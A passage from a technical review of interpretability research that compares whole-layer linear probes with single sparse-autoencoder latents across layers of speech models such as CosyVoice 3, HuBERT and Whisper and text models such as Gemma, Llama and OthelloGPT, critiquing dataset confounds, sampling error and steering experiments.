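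Two labels are not enough to establish this. When Gemini used the label of latent 233 to tell its activating examples from others, its ROC-AUC was only 0.75, and audio labels at this layer averaged 0.653. Koriagin and colleagues acknowledge that the labeller and the scorer were the same model, which could inflate such scores. A better test would be how quickly the probe recovers as latents are added. They describe running it with up to 100 latents, but their tables give results only for one. Splitting would be a convincing explanation if two latents were enough to bring laughter at layer 20 back above 0.9, but if it took 50, the explanation would be more complicated.

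Such spreading does occur in another speech model. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a dictionary of 4,096 latents at layer 16 of the language model in IndexTTS2. They looked for latents that fired more often when a voice read a sentence with emotion than when the same voice read it neutrally. Emotion involved several latents, some of which were associated with particular acoustic features such as pitch. Steering a small set of them was enough to add or remove an emotion. They did not run a top-1 test, so their result does not contradict the score of 0.928 for emotion in CosyVoice 3, but it is a reason not to take that score as evidence of one latent per emotion.

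The probe and the steering also acted at different places. The probe looked only at the last 40-millisecond token of the prompt. A latent that fires on each burst of a laugh could easily be inactive by then, when the person may be drawing breath. Steering, by contrast, pushed the latent up at every new speech token. (Koriagin and colleagues give two accounts of whether it also changed the tokens of the prompt. Their main text says that it did not, and their appendix says that it did.)

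Finally, a latent can be useful for steering a concept without being good at detecting it. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025), a study of the Gemma 2 text models, scored latents separately for how well they matched the input and how well they predicted their own effect on the output. Latents with high output scores were much better for steering, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective, even when they seemed relevant to the concept. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise found that choosing the latents most strongly correlated with a behaviour was suboptimal for steering it. A top-1 test selects for detection, so a low score is weak evidence about steering.

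Koriagin and colleagues describe generating steered samples for each candidate latent and scoring the sound, but the appendix that should contain the results does not include them. If they chose latent 14834 because it produced laughter, its success shows only what the best of many candidates can do. They also added 60 times the latent's activation scale, which may push the model far outside its normal states. The experiment therefore shows that this direction can cause laughter, but not whether the model uses it when it produces laughter without steering.

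The experiment also does not show that layer 20 is a good place to steer, since Koriagin and colleagues report no steering at other layers. Verdini, Asonitis and colleagues (2026) compared layers in three text-to-speech models in *Controlling Speaking Rate in Autoregressive TTS via Activation Steering*. One was CosyVoice 2, which preceded CosyVoice 3 and uses the same 24-layer Qwen2.5-0.5B. They found a direction that separates slow from fast speech and steered the activations along it, one layer at a time. A probe could distinguish slow from fast speech almost perfectly at nearly every depth, but steering changed the speaking rate only in a band around the middle, and its effect faded towards the output. They chose layer 14 for CosyVoice 2. Latent 3024, however, greatly changed the speaking rate of CosyVoice 3 at layer 20. These results don't directly conflict, because the methods and models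 differ, but a middle layer might have given the same control with weaker steering.

### What else could the probes have detected?

The sweep's most serious weakness is that the positive and negative recordings in every probe came from different datasets, so any other difference between the datasets would help the probe as much as the property itself.

The recordings differ in many ways. He, Shang and colleagues (2025) built *Emilia*, the source of the neutral clips, from spontaneous speech in sources such as online videos. They removed background music with a separation program and discarded poor-quality clips. The laughter comes from volunteers who recorded themselves on their own equipment for a crowdsourcing site. In *Vocalsound*, Gong, Yu and Glass (2022) checked that these clips contained no speech, so a probe could score perfectly by detecting the absence of words rather than laughter.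 The emotional clips come from ESD, introduced in *Emotional Voice Conversion* (2021), and were acted and recorded indoors. VCTK's speakers read sentences aloud in a chamber built to suppress echoes (*Review of end-to-end speech synthesis technology based on deep learning*, 2021). All eleven accents were recorded there, so a single latent for echo-free sound could do well on all eleven accent probes.

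Such shortcuts are common in speech research. *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech* (2024) reports a classifier that identified patients with 87.6% accuracy from the silent parts of their recordings. Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise?*, tested five other clinical datasets and found that silence alone often did as well as the full recording. In one dataset of people who stutter, a classifier used the silences to infer where each recording had been made, with an F1 score of 0.89.

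CosyVoice 3's tokenizer might protect the language model from some of this, because it compresses the sound heavily and Du, Gao and colleagues trained it mostly to preserve the words. But the compression also discards some of what distinguishes a laugh from other vocal sounds. Du, Gao and colleagues tested the speech-understanding model behind the tokenizer on naming vocal sounds, using clips that *AIR-Bench* (2024) took from VocalSound. Its accuracy was 90.7% without the compression step and 61.3% with it. If the tokens blur these sounds this much, a perfect score for telling laughter from speech is more likely to rest on easier cues, such as the absence of words.

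The scores at layer 0 are also suspicious. If layer 0 really is the embedding output, the probe could use only one speech token from the end of the clip, yet it distinguished emotional clips from neutral ones with an average ROC-AUC of 0.966 and accented clips from neutral ones with 0.896. The token can reflect more than its own 40 milliseconds, because the tokenizer processes the recording through 12 transformer blocks before assigning tokens. Even so, a token from the end of a clip seems more likely to reflect the sound of the room than a Scottish accent.

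Better controls were available in the same datasets. VocalSound includes sighs, coughs and sneezes from the people who laughed. In ESD, every speaker also says the same sentences in a neutral voice, and in VCTK, one accent could serve as the negative class for another. Koriagin and colleagues could also have kept each speaker's clips together when dividing the data. They report balancing the classes in each fold but don't mention speakers, so a probe may have been tested on voices that were in its training data. They acknowledge that the Welsh and New Zealand accents each come from a single speaker, which makes the accent impossible to separate from the voice.

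The two curves still differ. Something distinguishes the two sets of clips at every layer, and a single latent captures it much better at layer 16 than at layer 20, but it is unclear whether that something is laughter.

### How firm are the peaks?

The exact position of each peak means little. Laughter scores 0.924 at layer 12 and 0.929 at layer 16, emotion scores 0.927 and 0.928 at the same two layers, and accent scores 0.925 at layer 8 and 0.923 at layer 12. Koriagin and colleagues give no error bars for these scores. With 500 clips in each class, a standard formula gives a sampling error of a little under 0.01 for a ROC-AUC near 0.93. That is larger than any of these differences, though the error of a difference would be somewhat smaller because the same clips were used at every layer. The sweep also skipped most of the layers, so the true peak could be at one of those.

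Laughter's fall of 0.234 between layers 16 and 20 is far too large to be this kind of sampling error. But each layer has its own autoencoder, and retraining it from a different random start could produce different latents and a different winner. Emotion's average score suggests that the test may be unstable, since it drops from 0.886 at layer 4 to 0.763 at layer 8 and returns to 0.927 at layer 12, although the whole-layer probe's score barely changes. Without training several autoencoders per layer, we can't tell whether laughter's low score at layer 20 is due to the layer or to the particular autoencoder trained on it.

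The latent was also chosen using weights averaged over all five folds, so the test clips in each fold influenced the choice. This could make the top-1 scores slightly too high, but choosing by weight rather than by performance could make them too low. All of the results come from the 0.5-billion-parameter version of CosyVoice 3. There is also a 1.5-billion-parameter version, and Koriagin and colleagues warn that their findings may not carry over to larger models.

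## Do speech recognisers and other audio models show the same gap?

Nobody knows yet whether audio models show the same gap. Researchers have probed every layer of dozens of speech models, and a few have trained sparse autoencoders on some of the same models. But the CosyVoice 3 sweep by Koriagin and colleagues appears to be the only audio study that scores both the whole layer and a single unit at each layer it covers. The other work shows that the best layer for decoding depends heavily on how the model was trained, and that a property can be read from one unit even when a thousand others also carry it.

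### Where can a probe read speech?

Most of this work concerns speech *encoders*, which turn a recording into a sequence of vectors, typically one for every 20 milliseconds. HuBERT, wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM are self-supervised, meaning they learned without transcripts, by predicting something about stretches of speech hidden during training. Whisper, a speech recogniser, learned from recordings paired with text. The smaller versions of these encoders have 12 transformer layers.

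Huo and Dunbar (2026), in *Do speech foundation models really learn words?*, trained linear probes to identify the phoneme, or speech sound, at each moment of a recording. These are the accuracies:

| Layer | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

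Probe accuracy rises to a plateau in HuBERT, while in wav2vec 2.0 it levels off and then drops in the last two layers. The peaks are clearer for words. A probe choosing among 8,217 words did best at layers 9 and 10 of HuBERT and layers 7 and 8 of wav2vec 2.0, with an accuracy of just over 90%. But in CosyVoice 3, whole-layer probes for laughter reached their highest accuracy by layer 8 and stayed there. One likely reason is that telling laughter from ordinary speech is much easier than identifying one word among thousands, so a layer can lose a lot of information about laughter before the probe's accuracy falls.

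Pasad (2025), in *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?*, compared more models, mostly using canonical correlation analysis in place of probing. This method finds the weighted sums of a layer's coordinates that correlate best with weighted sums of the labels. By this measure, phonetic and word content was highest in the middle layers of wav2vec 2.0, while HuBERT's phonetic content was highest in its final layers. Whisper's phonetic content peaked before the last layer, but its word content kept rising through the last layer.

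*Layer-wise Minimal Pair Probing Reveals Contextual Grammatical-Conceptual Hierarchy in Speech Representations* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested grammar and meaning in 16 speech models. It used 116,300 pairs of synthesised sentences that differ in a single word, such as "The hospital appreciates Claire" and "The hospitals appreciates Claire". At every layer, a linear probe classified sentences as acceptable or unacceptable. In the self-supervised models, accuracy peaked in the middle of the network, at over 90% for syntax, and fell sharply in the last few layers. In the speech recognisers and the encoders of audio language models (models that answer questions about sound), accuracy levelled off or kept rising. Syntax became decodable at earlier layers than word endings did, and accuracy for meaning never rose far above 60%. All the sentences were in English and in one synthetic voice.

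Closely related properties can follow the same curve across layers. *[b] = [d]* (2026) tests whether speech sounds obey a kind of arithmetic, in which the vector for [d] minus the vector for [t] plus the vector for [p] lands near the vector for [b]. How well this arithmetic worked varied with depth in much the same way for nearly all the phonological features tested.

However, the layer where a property peaks can depend on the measure. For phonetic content in data2vec, another self-supervised model, Pasad found that mutual information was highest at layer 4 and then fell steadily, while a linear classifier's accuracy stayed high through the middle and late layers. A researcher could therefore pick quite different layers of the same model for the same property, depending on the measure used.

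### How training moves the peak

Pasad attributes the late decline in wav2vec 2.0 to its training target, which comes from near the model's own input. For each hidden stretch of audio, the model has to identify the output of its first layers, which are convolutional, and its last transformer layers come to resemble that output again. HuBERT instead predicts cluster labels computed from one of its own middle layers, which may work somewhat like phonetic categories. In an earlier round of training, HuBERT's targets were clusters of simple acoustic measurements, and phonetic content peaked at a lower layer.

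Mohebbi, Chrupała and colleagues (2024) tested this more directly in *Post-hoc Disentanglement of Textual and Acoustic Features in Pre-trained Speech Encoders*, comparing wav2vec 2.0 with a version trained further on transcribed speech. In the original model, the middle layers were best for transcription and the last layers were useless for it. After the extra training, transcription from the last layers improved sharply, while emotion became harder to recognise there. The two versions share an architecture, so the extra training is the obvious cause.

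Mohebbi and colleagues also trained two small networks to split each activation into a textual part and an acoustic part. The textual part was good enough for transcription, but a probe using it predicted the speaker's gender at close to chance. This shows that the two kinds of information can be separated, but not that the encoder's own units keep them separate.

Whisper also seems to keep information about the speaker readable until later layers than other models do. In *Categorize Early, Integrate Late*, Roll, Bhalerao and colleagues (2026) found the layer where each of several properties was easiest to read in 24 encoders. For accent, that layer was on average about 67% of the way through the network in 12 Whisper models, against 34% in five other transformers. For the speaker's gender, the figures were 34% and 15%. Multilingual and English-only versions of Whisper hardly differed, and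 Roll and colleagues suspect that Whisper's mix of training tasks explains why its best layers come later.

This comparison does not isolate the effect of supervised training, because four of the five other transformers had also had some. Only WavLM was purely self-supervised. A peak's position also doesn't show how flat the curve is around it. Roll and colleagues' phoneme positions deserve little weight, because their phoneme probes never exceeded 17% accuracy, compared with 87% for Huo and Dunbar's.

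All of these studies measure how decodability, or a stand-in for it, changes with depth. None measures how few units carry a property at each layer, and He and colleagues list the lack of neuron-level analysis among their limitations. The studies therefore give no evidence on whether the best layer for a probe differs from the best layer for a single unit.

### Do word probes read words?

A word probe could succeed on a layer that encodes neighbouring phonemes but not words, because a few neighbouring phonemes nearly identify the word. Huo and Dunbar tested this by removing phoneme information from the activations. They fitted a regression that predicts an activation from its phoneme label alone, which roughly amounts to computing the average activation for each phoneme, and subtracted the prediction. They then did the same for pairs and triples of neighbouring phonemes.

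At layer 9 of HuBERT, the subtraction cut the phoneme probe's accuracy from 0.86 to 0.28. Always guessing the most common phoneme would score 0.12, so some phoneme information remained. Yet the word probe's results kept the same overall pattern across layers, including where they peaked.

Removing triples lowered word accuracy more. The drop was substantial at most layers, but less consistent at layers 9 and 10 of HuBERT and 7 and 8 of wav2vec 2.0. At those layers, the probe's accuracy stayed well above the 50% expected from guessing the most common word for each triple. So local sounds alone do not explain why words can be decoded there, although Huo and Dunbar accept that these layers may be combining longer stretches of sound without representing words as such.

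The subtraction also helped an algorithm group stretches of speech from layer 9 into candidate words without labels. The average mismatch between the phonemes of recordings in the same group fell from 0.51 to 0.46. A trained probe can give phoneme information less weight, but a clustering algorithm compares whole vectors, so information about something else interferes with the grouping.

Huo and Dunbar removed most of one property and the other survived, so in that sense they separated the two. But they worked on the whole vector and did not count the units that carry a word. Their results make the peak in word decodability more credible, but cannot show whether words are also best separated there.

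### Dictionaries at every layer

In *AudioSAE*, Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder at each of the 12 encoder layers of HuBERT-base and Whisper-small. Each autoencoder has 6,144 latents, eight for every coordinate, and about 50 are active at a time. They trained on a mixture of speech, music and other sounds.

In the part of their work closest to a top-1 test, they searched for single latents that could detect a labelled sound. They counted a latent as a detector if its F1 score exceeded 0.5 at any of a series of cut-offs. HuBERT had a laughter detector at layers 1 to 6 and a whispering detector at layers 1 to 5. One whispering latent, at layer 4, reached an F1 score of 0.6. Whisper had laughter detectors at layers 1, 6 and 9. They found no reliable detector for breathing or animal sounds in either model.

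HuBERT's laughter detectors are in the first half of the network, whereas CosyVoice 3's best laughter latent is about two-thirds of the way through. But Aparin and colleagues did not run a dense probe for laughter at the same layers, so laughter might also be most decodable early in HuBERT. The standard for counting a latent as a laughter detector was also fairly low. With thousands of latents and many cut-offs to choose from, some could pass by luck, and Aparin and colleagues don't mention testing the latents that passed on new recordings.

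The early layers are also where HuBERT's dictionaries are least reproducible. Aparin and colleagues trained a second set from a different random start and looked for matching latents. Two latents matched if the moments when both were active made up more than half of the moments when either was. On recordings of read speech, the share of latents with a match was:

| HuBERT layer | 1 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 12 |
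|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latents with a match | 7% | 29% | 48% | 70% | 51% |

The paper's summary gives the stable share as over 50%, but of these five layers only 10 and 12 reach that level. Another training run might produce a different whispering detector at layer 4, or none. CosyVoice 3's top-1 scores are uncertain for the same reason.

### One unit to read a vowel, a thousand to erase it

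Aparin and colleagues also tested how many latents carry a vowel, using recordings of five people saying the letters of the alphabet. At layer 12 of HuBERT, they ranked the latents by how well each one distinguished the letter "A". They then removed latents in that order, retraining a classifier after each removal. They had to remove 1,152 latents, about 19% of the dictionary, to make "A" almost unrecognisable to the classifier. It still recognised the other vowels well until they had removed over 27% of the latents.

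They also ran the test in reverse at layer 9, starting with no latents and adding the best ones first. One or two latents were enough to distinguish a vowel from the others with high accuracy. One or two of HuBERT's raw coordinates were enough too, so the dictionary was not what made this possible. (High accuracy is less impressive here than it sounds. If the five vowels are equally common, a classifier that always answers "no" is right 80% of the time.)

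The two results would be compatible even if they came from the same layer. Adding units shows how few are enough to read a property, while removing them shows how redundant the coding is, because the classifier can use any informative units that remain.

Suppose 100 units each hold a copy of a yes-or-no property plus independent, bell-shaped noise. In each unit, the average for "yes" is d standard deviations above the average for "no". A classifier that averages m of these units has a ROC-AUC of

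ROC-AUC = Φ(d√m / √2)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. If d is 3, a single unit scores 0.98. After someone removes 99 of the 100 units, the last one still scores 0.98, and the property becomes unreadable only when that one goes too.

A property can also remain decodable from many units that each encode it weakly. With d equal to 0.1, one unit scores 0.53, barely better than guessing, but a thousand together score 0.99. A vowel might therefore have one or two excellent latents and many weaker ones that nobody would call vowel latents.

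The figure of 1,152 also depends on the classifier. When Aparin and colleagues used a standard penalty on large weights, removing 160 to 400 latents was enough. They prefer the unpenalised classifier, because a penalty can stop the classifier from using information that is still there. But they had more latents than training recordings, and they acknowledge that it was numerically unstable.

The other vowels remained decodable after the latents for "A" were removed, which Aparin and colleagues take as a sign of disentanglement. But if those vowels are also redundantly coded, they could have remained decodable even if many of the removed latents had carried them, and the result would be weaker evidence that the latents for "A" carry little else.

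More complex properties took more latents both to detect and to erase. Between 10 and 150 latents captured most of the information needed to tell men from women or clean speech from noisy speech, while distinguishing among five accents or five emotions took 500 to 3,000. Erasing accent required removing about 2,000.

A layer could easily do well on sufficiency and badly on redundancy. One good unit is enough to detect laughter, even if other units carry the same information, but deleting a speaker's accent means dealing with every unit that encodes it. Aparin and colleagues have dictionaries at every layer, but they do not compare a dense probe with a single latent across those layers, so their results cannot show whether the best layer differs between the two.

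### Compact and spread-out codes

The number of units that represent a property also varies between encoders. Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues audited seven frozen audio encoders in *Faithful Is Not Interpretable* (2026). In CLAP-HTSAT, which was trained to match sounds with written descriptions, about eight latents on average held the evidence for a label. In the speech encoders, the evidence was spread over larger sets of more polysemantic latents.

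Batra and colleagues also found that a measurement of a whole layer can miss changes in its units. When they degraded the recordings, the direction of a Whisper model's activations hardly changed, but the latents that a classifier relied on stopped firing. The Whisper model's score fell further than any other model's.

They saw a similar mismatch with *transcoders*, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict the next layer's activations instead of rebuilding the current layer's. Some transcoders explained up to 99.8% of the variation in the next layer, but across the transitions between layers, the correlation between explained variance and monosemanticity was only 0.12. If the same is true of autoencoders, a dictionary that reconstructs a layer well need not have monosemantic latents. These results are a reason not to infer separation from a whole-layer score, but they don't show whether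 the best layer for a dense probe is also the best layer for single units.

### Choosing the layer first

Mariotte, Lebourdais and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Make Audio Foundation Models More Explainable*, did measure both decodability and an aspect of separation, but not at every layer. They worked with recordings of 20 professional singers using ten techniques, such as vibrato and trills. First, they trained a linear probe for singing technique at every layer of four audio models. Then they trained autoencoders at only two layers of each:

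| Model | First layer chosen, probe accuracy | Second layer chosen, probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AST (general audio) | 6, 81.8% | 12, 82.0% |
| WavLM (speech) | 1, 72.5% | 12, 55.0% |
| HuBERT (speech) | 3, 73.0% | 12, 59.8% |
| MERT (music) | 4, 72.5% | 7, 76.2% |

Layer 12 was the control for WavLM and HuBERT. AST's accuracy was stable from layer 3 to layer 12, so its two layers come from a plateau rather than separate peaks.

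Each dictionary had 2,048 latents, and Mariotte and colleagues varied the sparsity, the share of latents that had to be inactive, from 75% to 99%. They computed informativeness and completeness for 88 acoustic measurements, including pitch, loudness and the resonances of the vocal tract, and averaged the ten highest values of each score. Informativeness stayed close to that of the original activations until sparsity became very high. Completeness rose with sparsity and exceeded that of the original activations, so the latents concentrated the same information in fewer units.

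Part of the dictionaries' advantage over the original activations may come from the completeness formula, which compares the number of units used with the number available. A measurement that depends equally on 50 units has a completeness of 0.41 in a layer with 768 coordinates and 0.49 in a dictionary with 2,048 latents. This effect cannot explain why completeness also rose with sparsity among dictionaries of the same size. Mariotte and colleagues consider that rise expected, since the same information has to fit into fewer active latents.

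Mariotte and colleagues chose the layers by probe accuracy, so their study could not find a layer where the probe does only moderately well but the latents are unusually clean. They trained no dictionary on HuBERT's layers 4 to 11. The probes also predicted singing technique, whereas completeness was computed for acoustic measurements. This matters because the best layer depends on the property. The early layers of WavLM and HuBERT were best for predicting pitch, but layer 12, where the singing probe did much worse, was better for the resonances that distinguish vowels. Testing whether probe accuracy and completeness peak at different layers would require training a dictionary at every layer and computing both scores for the same property.

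## Do text language models show the same gap?

Text models show parts of the same gap, but nobody seems to have run the test on a text model that Koriagin and colleagues ran on CosyVoice 3, with a whole-layer probe and a single-unit probe for the same property at each layer. Three older studies come close. In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues measured how many neurons it takes to read a property, but they mostly reported only the best layer. RAVEL, a 2024 benchmark, follows one property through the layers, but it measures control over the model's output instead of decodability. A 2025 study of an Othello-playing model reports a probe curve and a count of good latents, but for different properties. Most newer sweeps cover only one side of the comparison.

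### Word pairs in early layers, contexts in the middle

Gurnee and colleagues trained sparse probes at every layer of seven Pythia models for over 100 properties, ranging from parts of speech and programming languages to the occupations of famous people. Early layers represented many properties through combinations of polysemantic neurons, while middle layers had neurons that seemed dedicated to one property.

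Their clearest early example is "social security", which stands out in the sum of three polysemantic neurons. They show similar results for all 21 of their compound words in layers 1 to 3 of Pythia 1B, which has 16 layers. Word pairs suit this kind of storage because only one pair can end at a given token, which limits interference between pairs that share a neuron.

The models' weights support the same conclusion. In an idealised version of this scheme, a neuron should stay inactive unless several inputs add up, which requires large input weights and a strongly negative constant. Gurnee and colleagues multiplied the size of each neuron's input weights by its constant, and the early layers stood out sharply. They concluded that the first quarter of the MLP layers uses substantially more superposition than the rest. This evidence is indirect because it depends on the idealised scheme being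 roughly right.

The dedicated neurons in the middle layers mostly respond to the context of a whole passage. One is the French neuron described earlier. Another, in layer 6 of Pythia 1B, fires on the word "return" only in Go code, although many programming languages use the same keyword. Fixing one such neuron at zero raised the loss by only 0.2% in the 6.9-billion-parameter model, compared with the 8% reported earlier for French in the 70-million-parameter model. The larger model has about 43 times as many neurons, so a single neuron could affect the loss much less and still be just as selective. Gurnee and colleagues think these neurons are monosemantic, but they caution again that this is extremely hard to prove.

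The early-layer and middle-layer results concern different properties, so they don't yet show a gap between the best layers for any one property. They don't show that "social security" gets its own neuron in the middle of the network, or that French is tangled near the start. The summary curves can't settle this either, because Gurnee and colleagues plotted performance against k using the best layer for each property, which hides any difference between layers.

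They did find a large gap within single layers. On a dataset of true and false statements, probes on a few neurons did poorly, and accuracy kept improving up to about 1,024 neurons, where it reached 90% at the best layer. They had hoped to find a "falsehood" neuron, but suspect that the probe instead detected a pattern of confusion after an unexpected ending. For prefixes and suffixes, a dense probe was also fairly accurate, but they found no sparse representation.

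A property that needs several neurons is not necessarily tangled, however. Gurnee and colleagues found separate neurons for several kinds of athletes. A probe for athletes in general would need all of them, even if each neuron were perfectly clean. (The neurons turned out to respond to the sports in general, and the one for ice hockey players seemed to be a neuron for Canada.)

### Word pairs in newer models

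Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, repeated the word-pair test on newer models with 1,500 pairs. Each probe had to distinguish a pair from passages that contained only one of its two words in the same position. They compared neurons with the units of transcoders, here trained to predict an MLP's output from its input. These are the average ROC-AUC scores for Gemma 3 4B:

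| Layer | One neuron | Eight neurons | One transcoder unit | Eight transcoder units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.891 | 0.991 | 0.988 | 0.996 |
| 1 | 0.886 | 0.982 | 0.977 | 0.990 |
| 2 | 0.854 | 0.987 | 0.985 | 0.995 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.985 | 0.984 | 0.996 |
| 4 | 0.871 | 0.984 | 0.973 | 0.991 |
| 5 | 0.874 | 0.984 | 0.964 | 0.988 |

Here the property is the same at every layer, and the gap between one neuron and eight stays between 0.10 and 0.13. In Qwen 3 4B the gap is smaller, between 0.03 and 0.05, and also fairly steady. Because eight neurons are not a dense probe and Gemma 3 4B has 34 layers, these results don't show whether word pairs have cleaner neurons in the middle of the network, where Gurnee and colleagues found the context neurons.

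The single-neuron scores also overstate disentanglement, because a top-1 test does not check whether a unit responds most strongly to the phrase it detects. For each word pair, Shabalin and Piotrowski took the best single unit from these six layers and found the passage in a large collection of web text that activated it most. For Gemma 3 4B, that passage contained the word pair for 75.6% of the transcoder units and 0.0% of the neurons. A neuron can therefore score nearly 0.9 on a test built around one phrase and still respond most strongly to something else.

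The 75.6% figure doesn't hold for every dictionary. In Qwen 3 4B, a transcoder trained with an extra objective that rewards small subsets of the dictionary matched 21.7% of the pairs, while one trained without it matched only 2.6%, despite similar ROC-AUC scores. Neurons sometimes do better than they did above, as in Gemma 4 26B, a *mixture-of-experts* model, which splits much of each MLP into 128 small networks and uses only a few of them for each token. Neurons in those small networks matched 20.1% of the pairs. Shabalin and Piotrowski treat this as preliminary evidence that models with many more neurons can represent more specific properties in single neurons.

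Neurons did better than transcoder units on broader properties. On 113 tasks covering sentiment, code, factual recall and other subjects, the best neuron in Gemma 3 4B had an average ROC-AUC of 0.877, compared with 0.849 for the best transcoder unit. With 16 neurons, the average was 0.919. As in the 2023 study, though, these averages use the best layer for each task.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also found a change with depth that fits the pattern described earlier. They counted transcoder units whose input and output directions closely matched those of a single neuron. In Gemma 3 4B, such units accounted for almost none of the transcoder's activity in the early layers and more than half of it from about the middle onwards. One explanation they offer is that early neurons are more polysemantic, so copying them is less useful for a transcoder. But they add that the number of matches in early layers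 depends on how the transcoder's training starts, and that the trend does not hold strictly in Qwen.

Even neurons in later layers may have less clear meanings than they seem to. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested units at layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B by giving a language model ten passages for each of two units and asking it which unit another passage belonged to. The model did about as well with neurons as with transcoder units when it saw only the passages that activated each unit most, but noticeably worse with neurons when the passages were sampled from the whole range of activity. A neuron may therefore have one clear meaning when it is strongly active and several when it is not.

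### Changing a city's country

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested separation by changing a model's activations. Its benchmark contains cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, each with several attributes. A city, for example, has a country, language, continent, time zone, latitude and longitude. The aim is to find a part of the activation that controls one attribute without affecting the others.

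Suppose the attribute is country. The researcher gives the model the prompt "Tokyo is a large city" and saves the part of the activation that is supposed to encode the country. The researcher then prompts the model for the country of Paris and replaces the same part of the new activation with the saved one. If that part encodes the country, the answer should change from France to Japan. The researcher also makes this replacement for the prompt "People in Paris speak", where the answer should still be French.

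Repeating this for many pairs of cities gives three scores:

Cause = share of prompts about the chosen attribute where the answer changes to the second city's value

Iso = share of prompts about other attributes where the answer stays the same, averaged over those attributes

Disentangle = ½ (Cause + Iso)

Replacing the whole activation would tend to give high Cause and low Iso. If the replacement did nothing, Iso would be perfect and Cause would be close to zero, so Disentangle would be about 0.5. A score is therefore evidence of separation only if it is well above 0.5.

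Huang and colleagues tested several ways of finding which part of the residual stream to replace in Llama2-7B, a 32-layer model. They always intervened at the last token of the name. Their best method, Multi-task Distributed Alignment Search (MDAS), learns a set of directions from examples of the desired outcome. Its training rewards replacements that change the chosen attribute and penalises those that change other attributes. They tested it on names that were not in the training data.

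In the first few layers, MDAS had a low Cause score for country because what it learned did not work for new cities. Cause was fairly high from layer 8 on, but Iso was only about 0.5 at layer 8, so changing the country also spoiled about half of the answers about other attributes. By layer 16, Iso had risen to 0.8, and Disentangle reached its highest value there. The model's answer about the country could therefore be controlled well before the layer at which the country was well separated from the city's other attributes.

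This gap is similar to the one in CosyVoice 3, but not the same. The Cause score measures control by intervention, not probe accuracy, and Huang and colleagues do not report a probe curve that would show whether a linear probe can read the country before layer 8 or keeps improving until much later. Disentanglement is also measured differently, because MDAS looks for a subspace rather than a few units. It did well with about 4% of the dimensions, or roughly 160 of the 4,096 in each activation, and a subspace of that size can separate country from language even if no single neuron or latent does.

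A low Iso score could also mean that the model works out a city's language from its country in later layers. Changing the country at layer 8 would then change the language too, even if layer 8 stores the two separately. In that case, Iso would rise with depth because the model had already worked out the other attributes, not because the layers had become less tangled. Huang and colleagues found country and language hard to separate with all five of their supervised methods, and describe the side effects as seemingly unavoidable.

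In later work on the same benchmark, scores also peaked or levelled off near the middle of the network, but not at one exact layer. *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) scored the country attribute at all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B, on a scale from 0 to 100. A sparse autoencoder did best at layer 14, with 57.6, and a method that selects individual coordinates did best at layer 15, with 60.4. The paper's own method, which groups activations into regions and describes how they vary within each region, stayed at about 63 from layer 17 onwards. So the best layer depends partly on the method, even with the same model, property and score.

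The autoencoder's weak result is not unusual. In the original study, autoencoders averaged 48.6 on new names across all the attributes, slightly below the score expected from an intervention with no effect, while MDAS averaged 60.1. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a larger benchmark that applies RAVEL to newer models, found that autoencoder latents were no better than ordinary coordinates for this kind of task, and that methods trained on examples of the desired outcome did best. A curve based on an autoencoder may therefore underestimate how well a layer separates an attribute.

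### A model that plays Othello

*How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (Du, Hong and colleagues, 2025) compares probes and latents in OthelloGPT, a small eight-layer transformer trained to predict the next move in random legal games of the board game Othello. The model's input is only a list of moves, so it has to track the pieces on the board itself.

At every layer, Du, Hong and colleagues trained linear probes to tell whether each square was empty, held a piece of the player whose turn it was, or held an opponent's piece. Accuracy rose with depth in both of their runs. They also trained sparse autoencoders on each layer and looked for latents that predicted *stability*, meaning that a piece can no longer be flipped to the other colour. They counted every pairing of a latent and a square where the latent predicted stability with a ROC-AUC above 0.8. Adding up the counts they list for the most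 active latents gives these totals:

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First run | 8 | 45 | 46 | 47 | 18 | 16 | 6 | 6 |
| Second run | 19 | 33 | 32 | 44 | 26 | 14 | 14 | 17 |

A few rows in their lists don't match their totals, so these figures are approximate. In both runs, good latents for stability are most common in layers 2 to 4, while the probes keep improving in later layers.

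This may not be the same gap, because the probes predicted who held each square and the latents predicted stability. A dense probe for stability might also do best in layers 2 to 4, in which case there would be no gap. It would be fairer to compare the probes with latents that predicted who held each square. Du, Hong and colleagues looked for these too, but they present the results as maps of the board rather than as a score for each layer.

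The decline after layer 4 is also much steeper in the first run than in the second, where layer 5 has nearly as many good pairings as layers 2 and 3. Du, Hong and colleagues acknowledge this variation and suggest that their "stability" latents may instead respond to simpler things, such as pieces on edges and in corners.

Their scores support that suspicion. In the first run, the best pairings at layers 1, 2 and 4 had ROC-AUCs of 0.881, 0.950 and 0.900, and all three involved a corner square. A piece in a corner can never be flipped, so a latent that only detected an occupied corner would get a high score. The labels are also flawed. As Du, Hong and colleagues describe their rule, any piece on an edge next to a stable piece counts as stable, whatever its colour, but White can flip a black piece beside a white corner by playing on its other side.

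### Newer sweeps

Among newer work, *AdaptiveK* (2025) comes closest to a full comparison. It introduces an autoencoder that varies the number of active latents with the complexity of the input. It scores probes that use all the latents and probes that use only the best one, two or five, and includes results by layer for Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. But its purpose is to compare autoencoder designs, and it does not examine whether the two kinds of probe perform best at different layers.

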